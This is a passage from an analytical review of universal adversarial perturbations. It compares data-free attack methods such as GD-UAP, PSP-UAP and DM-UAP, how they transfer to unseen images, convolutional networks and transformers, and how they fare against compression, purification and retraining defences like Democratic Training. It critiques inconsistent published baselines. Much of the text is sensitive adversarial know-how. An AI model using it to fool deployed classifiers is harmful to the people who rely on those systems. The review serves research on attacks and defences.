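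Photographs helped more when the perturbation had to work on another editor. On InstructPix2Pix, which follows instructions such as "make it snow", a perturbation fitted to jigsaws gave an LPIPS of 0.464, while one fitted to real images with the same loss gave 0.514. This gap of 0.050 is larger than the 0.028 gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The photographs did not have to match the test pictures. The researchers fitted a perturbation with the suppression loss alone to ImageNet photographs, after removing 136 classes related to the ten test classes. Its LPIPS was 0.485, compared with 0.490 for one fitted to general web images.

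The universal perturbation also compares well with methods that compute a separate perturbation for each photograph. The strongest of these reached an LPIPS of 0.584 with a perturbation budget of 16 and took about five minutes per picture on an ordinary processor. The full universal version did better with a smaller budget and almost no computing time, and the data-free version came close.

An opponent who has the protected picture has plenty of time to remove the perturbation. JPEG compression raised the CLIP similarity of the full version from 0.673 to 0.698. Noisy upscaling, which uses a diffusion model to rebuild the picture, raised it to 0.723, removing about 70% of the protective effect. Protection also failed on some pictures that resembled the target, such as a bear when the target was a tiger, and on edits that replaced a very large or very small part of the picture.

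Using one pattern for all pictures creates a weakness that separate perturbations don't have. Anyone with both the protected and unprotected versions of one photograph can subtract one from the other, recover most of δ, and remove it from every other picture that carries it. The researchers point out that different target pictures, even of the same subject, produce different perturbations. This limits the damage only if publishers use many perturbations and keep track of which pictures share one.

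## When a perturbation carries over to unseen images and models

Researchers usually test data-free attacks on ImageNet photographs, using a surrogate and a target that were both trained on ImageNet. The attacker has no images, but the surrogate learned from more than a million of them. Someone attacking a private model may not know which photographs it was trained on or which classes it can predict. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less effective attacks are without that knowledge.

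### Surrogates trained on scraped photographs

Jalwana and colleagues list 18 earlier attacks and find that nearly all were tested on targets whose training data and labels overlapped with the surrogate's. They argue that two networks that have learned the same data well represent it in similar ways, so a perturbation that disturbs one should disturb the other. Training on different photographs or classes should weaken that link. They call this a lemma but give no proof, and support it instead with heat maps of network attention.

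To remove the overlap, they wrote a program that collected about two million pictures for ImageNet's classes from Flickr, Google and similar services. The experiments used 25 classes of things common outdoors. They removed irrelevant pictures by hand, about a quarter of the total, and trained surrogates on roughly 1,000 pictures per class. Some surrogates had 14 or 25 classes, and others only separated one class, such as koalas, from everything else.

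They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation, to fool these surrogates. Its perturbations don't depend on the image, so an attacker can add the same one to any image. The targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives results for surrogates that were also trained on ImageNet.

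| Surrogates | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 20.51 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121 | 22.98 | – | – | – |
| The same two and ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| The same two, VGG-11 and VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| The same two, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

With two ResNets among four surrogates, accuracy fell by 58 to 61 points, compared with 71.93 points when surrogates and targets used the same data and classes. Most of the attack's effect therefore carried over to different photographs. Using more surrogates and more classes generally strengthened the attack, although the best result came from 14 classes rather than 25.

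The gap of 11 to 14 points may reflect more than shared data. The ImageNet surrogates also had 1,000 classes and far more training images, which could make them better surrogates for any target. In a related experiment, Jalwana and colleagues trained the generators on ImageNet's validation images. If they did the same here and then tested on those images, the figures in the last column would be too high.

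The scraped-data results may also be too favourable to the attacker. The paper calls the setting a "pure" black box, but 15 of the 25 class names come from ImageNet, including all of the first 14. The generators learned from pictures of only six classes, all from ImageNet, and were tested on the same six: trailer trucks, tanks, police vans, military uniforms, gorillas and koalas. The attacker therefore knew some of the classes the target could recognise, and the results don't show how well the perturbations would work on images of other classes.

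The photographs may not have been very different either. ImageNet's creators also collected pictures through web searches, and Jalwana and colleagues report no check for duplicates. Each target model also had a similar design among the surrogates, as with VGG-13 and VGG-16. The experiment is best read as a test on different photographs from the same domain.

These results are weaker evidence about a single fixed perturbation, because the generators behind the table accept many noise inputs and produce a different perturbation for each. When Jalwana and colleagues trained one to produce a single perturbation from a fixed input, the drop was 14.33 points instead of 20.51. They tried this only with two-class surrogates, so it is unknown how much of the 58 to 61 point drop would remain with a fixed perturbation. They also give no pixel budget for these tests and no clean accuracy on the six classes,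 which makes the drops hard to compare with those from other attacks.

In the reverse experiment, ImageNet networks were the surrogates and the classifiers trained on scraped pictures were the targets. Accuracy fell by an average of 31.05 points on two-class targets, 37.97 on 14-class targets and 49.91 on 25-class targets. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that classifiers with fewer classes are inherently more robust. However, part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if a perturbation pushes every picture into one class, a two-class classifier is still right about half the time on a balanced test, while a 25-class one is right 4% of the time. The individual results also vary a lot. With the same three surrogates, accuracy fell by 43.87 points on the 14-class targets but only 27.31 on the 25-class targets.

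An attacker who can query the target can also use its labels to train better surrogates. Jalwana and colleagues gradually changed a picture of one class, such as an aircraft carrier, towards another, such as "trailer truck", and used about six queries to find where the target's label changed. Training on pictures from either side of that point helps a surrogate approximate the target's decision boundary. Two-class surrogates trained on 10,000 such pictures per class improved the attack by 5.1%. Training on simple blends of two photographs improved it by about 3.5% and required ten times as many pictures. Both gains are small compared with the gain from adding more surrogates.

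### Target data hidden in data-free experiments

The surrogate's weights are the largest hidden source of information about the target data. An attacker who downloads an ImageNet network gets information it learned from the training photographs, and class impressions show that some of this information can be turned back into images. This advantage is realistic if the target is a public ImageNet classifier or a model fine-tuned from one, but much less so if a company trained the target from scratch on its own images.

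Naseer and colleagues came closest to a test without this advantage when they trained a generator against a surrogate that had learned from chest X-rays. It fooled ImageNet networks far less often than a generator trained against an ImageNet surrogate. The drop in fooling rate was much larger than in Jalwana and colleagues' experiment, probably because their scraped pictures still showed ImageNet's classes.

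Mopuri and colleagues applied GD-UAP, which drives up a network's activations, to classifiers trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes. The fooling rates were 88.61% on CaffeNet and 83.37% on GoogLeNet. They fitted each perturbation to the network they attacked, so the experiment shows that the method also works on scene classifiers, but not that a perturbation made on an ImageNet network would fool a scene classifier.

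Researchers may also use target images to choose a method's settings. For PSP-UAP, which uses crops of the unfinished perturbation as its images, Lee and colleagues chose the transformations and the number of crops by measuring fooling rates on 1,000 ImageNet training images. They also set the share of convolutional layers in the loss separately for each surrogate, from 20% for Inception-v3 to 100% for AlexNet and both VGGs, as well as the temperature that softens the probabilities when the method weights its crops.

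The temperature matters little. When every network used the same value, the average fooling rate over five targets fell by 2.4 points for the VGG16 surrogate and 2.1 for ResNet152, and rose by 0.1 for GoogLeNet. There is no equivalent test for the share of layers, which probably matters more because TRM-UAP's results depended on the layer at which its loss stopped.

PSP-UAP also uses images to decide when to stop fitting. It measures the fooling rate on them at regular intervals and stops after several tests without a new high. Lee and colleagues do not name these images. They follow GD-UAP's setup elsewhere, so they may have used photographs from Pascal VOC, as Mopuri and colleagues did for ImageNet classifiers. Even if the images came from ImageNet, the harm would be limited, because the printed algorithm returns the latest perturbation rather than the best one, and the tests therefore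 decide only how long the fitting runs.

GD-UAP's stopping rule avoids target data more strictly. Mopuri and colleagues always took the 1,000 images used to decide when to stop optimizing from a different dataset than the target model's. They used ImageNet photographs when the target model was trained on Pascal VOC, and Places-205 when it was trained on street scenes. They also kept the method's settings the same for every task. But ImageNet resembles Pascal VOC, since both consist of photographs of everyday objects. An attacker with only X-rays might stop at a worse point.

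### Published baselines that disagree

Two papers from 2025 report very different fooling rates for the same older methods, even though both used the ImageNet validation set and a perturbation budget of 10.

| Network | GD-UAP in Yan and Tian | GD-UAP in Lee and colleagues | AT-UAP without data in Yan and Tian | AT-UAP without data in Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 87.02% | 85.24% | 56.80% | 96.66% |
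| VGG16 | 63.08% | 90.01% | 30.56% | 94.50% |
| VGG19 | 64.67% | 87.34% | 27.75% | 92.85% |
| ResNet152 | 37.30% | 45.96% | 19.40% | 73.15% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.44% | 45.87% | 24.27% | 82.60% |
| Average | 64.7% | 70.9% | 31.8% | 88.0% |

Yan and Tian use the original figures for GD-UAP, obtained with noise in the range of real images. Lee and colleagues don't state where theirs come from, but their figures for VGG16 and GoogLeNet match those in the TRM-UAP paper, which come from a rerun of GD-UAP. On VGG16, the rerun reached 90.01% without photographs, well above the 77.77% that Mopuri and colleagues reached with real ones, and a difference that large must come from the setup.

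One likely cause is that the researchers used different versions of the networks. The AlexNet row in Yan and Tian's column is for CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The original GoogLeNet had no batch normalisation, but the version in torchvision, a widely used software library, has it. If Mopuri and colleagues attacked the original and the later researchers attacked torchvision's version, that might explain why GD-UAP got weaker on GoogLeNet while it got stronger on both VGGs. Rerunning the published code on both versions would show whether this is the reason.

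The two papers' results for AT-UAP on VGG16 differ by 64 points, but the papers may not describe the same attack. Lee and colleagues give results for the version that Li and colleagues designed to work without images. Yan and Tian list their results under "Gaussian" noise and use the name "AT-UAP" for both Li and colleagues' method and the 2020 attack by Zhang, Benz and colleagues. Their figures might come from either method, fitted to plain noise.

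Two papers can report similar fooling rates for the same method on the surrogate network but different rates on other networks. Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues (who introduced DM-UAP) both report results for AT-UAP perturbations made on VGG16 with real images. Their fooling rates on VGG16 are 97.51% and 96.68%, but on ResNet152 they are 47.16% and 34.97%, and on GoogLeNet 53.63% and 42.39%. A method that leads by ten points on unseen networks may therefore have no real advantage if the results being compared come from different papers.

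### From one convolutional network to another

The next table shows how much less effective three recent methods are when the target network isn't the surrogate. Each row averages results over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152. The last column covers all 20 pairs of different networks.

| Method | Images used for fitting | On the surrogate | On the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntriUAP | None | 81.1% | 49.4% |
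| PSP-UAP | None | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| DM-UAP | 500 from ImageNet | 92.3% | 59.4% |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 from ImageNet | 95.9% | 64.3% |

All three methods lose between 20 and 33 points. DM-UAP, which alters the images and the surrogate's weights during fitting, does best on the surrogate, but PSP-UAP does better on the other networks without using any images. It leads DM-UAP with 10,000 images by six points, but the two papers' results for AT-UAP differ by at least that much. Still, the results don't suggest that target images are necessary for transfer between these networks.

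Perturbations transfer much better between similar networks. Those made on VGG16 changed between 82% and 94% of labels on VGG19, depending on the method. On ResNet152, the same perturbations changed 74.10% of labels with PSP-UAP, 49.97% with DM-UAP and 35.67% with IntriUAP, which follows the directions that the layers amplify most.

The budget matters about as much. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, Lee and colleagues found that PSP-UAP's average fooling rate over four networks, including the surrogate, was 50.09% at a budget of 8, 64.13% at 10 and 87.49% at 16. On Inception-v3, the hardest of the four to fool, the rate rose from 28.98% to 74.21%. An attack that seems to transfer poorly at the usual budget can therefore do well if the perturbation is allowed to be slightly more visible.

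### Transformers

Zhang and colleagues made perturbations on four transformers and tested them on the same five convolutional networks. The table gives average fooling rates.

| Surrogate | SPGD | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.53% | 45.51% | 48.62% | 54.58% |
| ViT-L | 30.05% | 39.23% | 45.07% | 49.95% |
| DeiT-S | 30.85% | 42.89% | 49.11% | 53.14% |
| DeiT-B | 32.82% | 35.89% | 36.62% | 39.50% |

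DM-UAP led with every surrogate. Its rates are mostly below the 59% to 64% it averaged between different convolutional networks, but the perturbations clearly carry over. ResNet152 was the hardest target, with rates from 23.22% to 38.31%. (The table's headings for VGG16 and GoogLeNet seem to have changed places, which doesn't affect the averages.)

These results show that a transformer can serve as a surrogate, but they don't show that a transformer is easy to fool. The supplement to the PSP-UAP paper also uses the transformer DeiT3 and ConvNeXt-B, a more modern convolutional network, as targets. The last column gives the average over the five older networks.

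| PSP-UAP surrogate | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.57% | 13.94% | 59.49% |
| DeiT3 | 19.98% | 9.54% | 43.05% |

The perturbation made on DeiT3 fooled the older networks more than four times as often as it fooled DeiT3 itself. The older networks are evidently much easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker has. Both fooling rates on DeiT3 are close to what random noise achieves on older networks, so PSP-UAP may have had almost no effect on DeiT3. Testing random noise on DeiT3 would show whether PSP-UAP had any effect.

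Lee and colleagues suggest that all universal perturbations, with or without data, transfer poorly to transformers. That is plausible, but Huang and colleagues showed that transformers aren't immune by fitting a tiled perturbation to ViT-B/16 itself. An obvious experiment would be to fit a perturbation to jigsaw images using a loss based on the transformer's output instead of the activation loss.

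### Compression and blurring

Many systems compress or resize pictures before classifying them, and a defender can add filters. Such processing removes part of the perturbation, but it also damages the picture, which can inflate the measured fooling rate. Suppose a filter alone changes the label of a clean photograph from "teapot" to "vase". If researchers compare the label after the attack and the filter with the original "teapot", they count the photograph as fooled even if the perturbation did nothing.

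Mopuri and colleagues also measured accuracy on clean pictures after each kind of processing, which provides a partial check. The table combines their results for GoogLeNet with Yan and Tian's for IntriUAP. Bilateral smoothing blurs a picture but is designed to preserve its edges. For JPEG, a lower percentage means stronger compression.

| Processing | Accuracy on clean pictures | Fooling rate, GD-UAP | Fooling rate, IntriUAP |
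|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74% | 71.44% | 60.42% |
| JPEG, 75% quality | 67.50% | 51.22% | 44.51% |
| JPEG, 50% quality | 64.16% | 41.84% | 42.54% |
| Gaussian blur | 58.12% | 35.62% | 46.31% |
| Median smoothing | 51.78% | 46.98% | 54.47% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28% | 21.50% | 26.74% |

Median smoothing lowers accuracy by 18 points, so it must change at least 18% of predicted labels on its own. If the fooling rates are measured against the labels predicted for unprocessed images, the filter may account for a large part of GD-UAP's 46.98% fooling rate. Light JPEG compression lowers accuracy by only 2.2 points, so most of the 51.22% fooling rate must come from the perturbation.

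Bilateral smoothing protects best, cutting GD-UAP's fooling rate by 50 points but lowering accuracy by 9.5 points. Mopuri and colleagues consider such losses of accuracy unacceptable. They are probably right for a system that attackers rarely target, since every user would get less accurate results. They note that image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of other images, requires a network trained on quilted pictures. Retraining might also recover some of the accuracy lost to simple filters.

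Yan and Tian claim that IntriUAP withstands processing significantly better than GD-UAP, and the blurring results support this. On GoogLeNet, IntriUAP starts 11 points behind but is ahead after each of the three filters, provided that both papers used the same filter settings. On VGG16, its rate after bilateral smoothing is 70.52%, compared with 35.8% for GD-UAP.

The claim is weaker for JPEG because Yan and Tian made an error in the comparison. The GD-UAP figures they list for 75% quality are the ones Mopuri and colleagues measured at 50%. At matching quality on GoogLeNet, GD-UAP is ahead at 75% and the two are about equal at 50%. On VGG16 they are also equal at 50%, at 49.40% for IntriUAP and 49.2% for GD-UAP. (Mopuri and colleagues' own table has a problem too. Its JPEG results for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are identical to the results without compression, which looks like a copying mistake.)

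JPEG compression weakened PSP-UAP's ResNet152 perturbation most on ResNet152 itself, the surrogate model. The fooling rate fell by 27 points there, but by only 14 on GoogLeNet and two on AlexNet. Compression may remove fine details that suit one particular network and leave the coarser patterns that work on several.

### Purification

Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression and two purifiers, which use a trained network to rebuild a clean picture. One purifier, NRP, is trained to undo perturbations. The other, DiffPure, adds noise to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The table gives average fooling rates on five networks.

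| Defence | SPGD | SGA | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 67.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| NRP | 49.4% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| DiffPure | 37.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% |

The methods differ by up to 12 points under JPEG, where DM-UAP keeps most of its strength, but they hardly differ under the purifiers. DM-UAP's rates under DiffPure are also nearly the same on all five networks, between 38.5% and 41.0%, although attacks fool some of these networks much more easily than others. One would expect both patterns if the purifier caused most of the label changes by altering the pictures.

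Zhang and colleagues report no figure for clean images after purification, so their results can't separate the effect of the perturbation from that of purification. If DiffPure alone changed 36% of labels, DM-UAP would add fewer than four points. The table therefore doesn't show that DM-UAP defeats purification, and its lead of one to two points over the other methods means little.

### Defences that change the network

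A defender can also train a network to counter perturbations, but it may work less well against attacks it wasn't trained on. The Perturbation Rectifying Network, an add-on that corrects images before classification, was trained on perturbations made with the original procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. On GoogLeNet, it cut that procedure's fooling rate from 78.5% to 21.35%. Mopuri and colleagues found that it cut the fooling rate of GD-UAP only from 71.44% to 46.60%.

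Training on perturbed images protects a network better when the images come from several other models. Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP on two Inception networks trained this way, and the perturbation, made on ResNet152, changed only 19.8% and 13.1% of their labels. Another defence limits how much a network's first layers can amplify a disturbance. Mopuri and colleagues tested a network with such layers against perturbations made from noise on VGG-13. These changed 30.96% of its labels, compared with 39.14% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the design helped but left the network vulnerable.

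Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a defence that doesn't require making any universal perturbations. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a layer's activity is spread over its neurons. They convert the activations of a layer into shares p that add up to 1 and compute

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

If four neurons have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28. If one neuron has 0.94 and the others have 0.02 each, the entropy is only 0.29. Sun and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations barely affect entropy in the early layers but lower it sharply in the deep ones. In those deep layers, the entropy follows that of the perturbation alone, which agrees with the earlier finding that the perturbation dominates the logits.

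The defence takes a clean picture x and changes it within the budget, step by step, until a deep layer's entropy is low. The result, x′, imitates the effect of a universal perturbation without aiming at any class. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower

α L(x′) + (1 − α) L(x),

where L is the usual classification loss for the correct label and α balances robustness against accuracy on clean pictures.

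Sun and colleagues tested the repair method on seven convolutional networks and five datasets, with eight targeted perturbations per network. On average, the share of images classified as the attacker's target class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. The repair took 19 minutes on average. When the perturbations were made in four other ways, average attack success rates after repair were 2.9% or less.

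A perturbation can reduce a model's accuracy even when it rarely produces the target class. After the repair, VGG19 assigned only 7.7% of pictures to the target class, but its accuracy under attack was 43.1%, about 23 points below its accuracy on clean pictures. The gap was about nine points on ResNet50 and eleven on GoogLeNet.

The next table compares the method with other defences. TRADES trains on perturbed images, and DensePure purifies each image several times and takes a vote. Selective feature regeneration adds layers that repair the network's internal features.

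| Defence | Targeted success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ready-made universal perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 |
| Clipping unusually large features | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7.3 |

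(The averages may not all cover the same networks. Democratic Training's covers seven, and those for TRADES and fine-tuning cover six.)

TRADES and DensePure protect better under attack than Democratic Training, although Sun and colleagues call Democratic Training, their own method, more effective. Democratic Training preserves more accuracy on clean images, which matters more if attacks are rare.

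The defender needs data that the attacker does not need. Democratic Training uses labelled clean images amounting to up to 5% of the training set, which could mean 60,000 for ImageNet. A hospital that receives a diagnostic network without its training scans would have to supply its own labelled scans.

These results leave two gaps for data-free attacks. Sun and colleagues' main tests use perturbations made for the networks before the repair, but an attacker with the repaired weights could fit a new one, much as Mopuri and colleagues trained a new generator against their retrained network. The tested perturbations also came from methods that normally use real images. GD-UAP and its successors try to raise activations throughout a layer, which might not lower the entropy in the same way. The method's success against several types of perturbation is encouraging, but it still needs to be tested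 against perturbations fitted to noise. Sun and colleagues leave transformers for later work.

### Conditions for carrying over

The table lists the conditions under which a perturbation made without target data works on new images and models.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The target resembles the surrogate | From VGG16, three methods fool VGG19 at 82–94% but ResNet152 at 36–74% | Strong for older convolutional networks |
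| The surrogate learned from images like the target's | Jalwana and colleagues: 58–61 points of accuracy lost with scraped pictures, 71.93 with shared data; Naseer and colleagues: much weaker with an X-ray surrogate | Moderate; the scraped pictures showed ImageNet classes, and both studies used generators |
| The attacker uses several surrogates | Jalwana and colleagues: the drop rises from 20.51 to 33.63 points with three two-class surrogates | Moderate; the perturbations were not single fixed patterns |
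| The target is a convolutional network | Lee and colleagues: 9.54% and 13.94% on DeiT3, 43–59% on older networks | Moderate; one transformer and one family of losses |
| The budget is large enough | Lee and colleagues: an average of 50.09% at a budget of 8 and 87.49% at 16 | Strong; the same pattern with four surrogates |
| The settings suit the surrogate | Lee and colleagues: one temperature for all networks costs at most 2.4 points on average | Weak; no equivalent test for the share of layers |
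| Nothing blurs or compresses the picture heavily | Mopuri and colleagues: bilateral smoothing cuts GD-UAP from 71.44% to 21.50% on GoogLeNet | Strong for simple filters |
| No purifier rebuilds the picture | Zhang and colleagues: three attacks within two points of each other under each purifier | Weak; no measurement of the purifier alone |
| The defender has not retrained the network | Sun and colleagues: targeted success falls from 79.4% to 2.8% | Moderate for attacks fitted to real images, untested for those fitted to noise |
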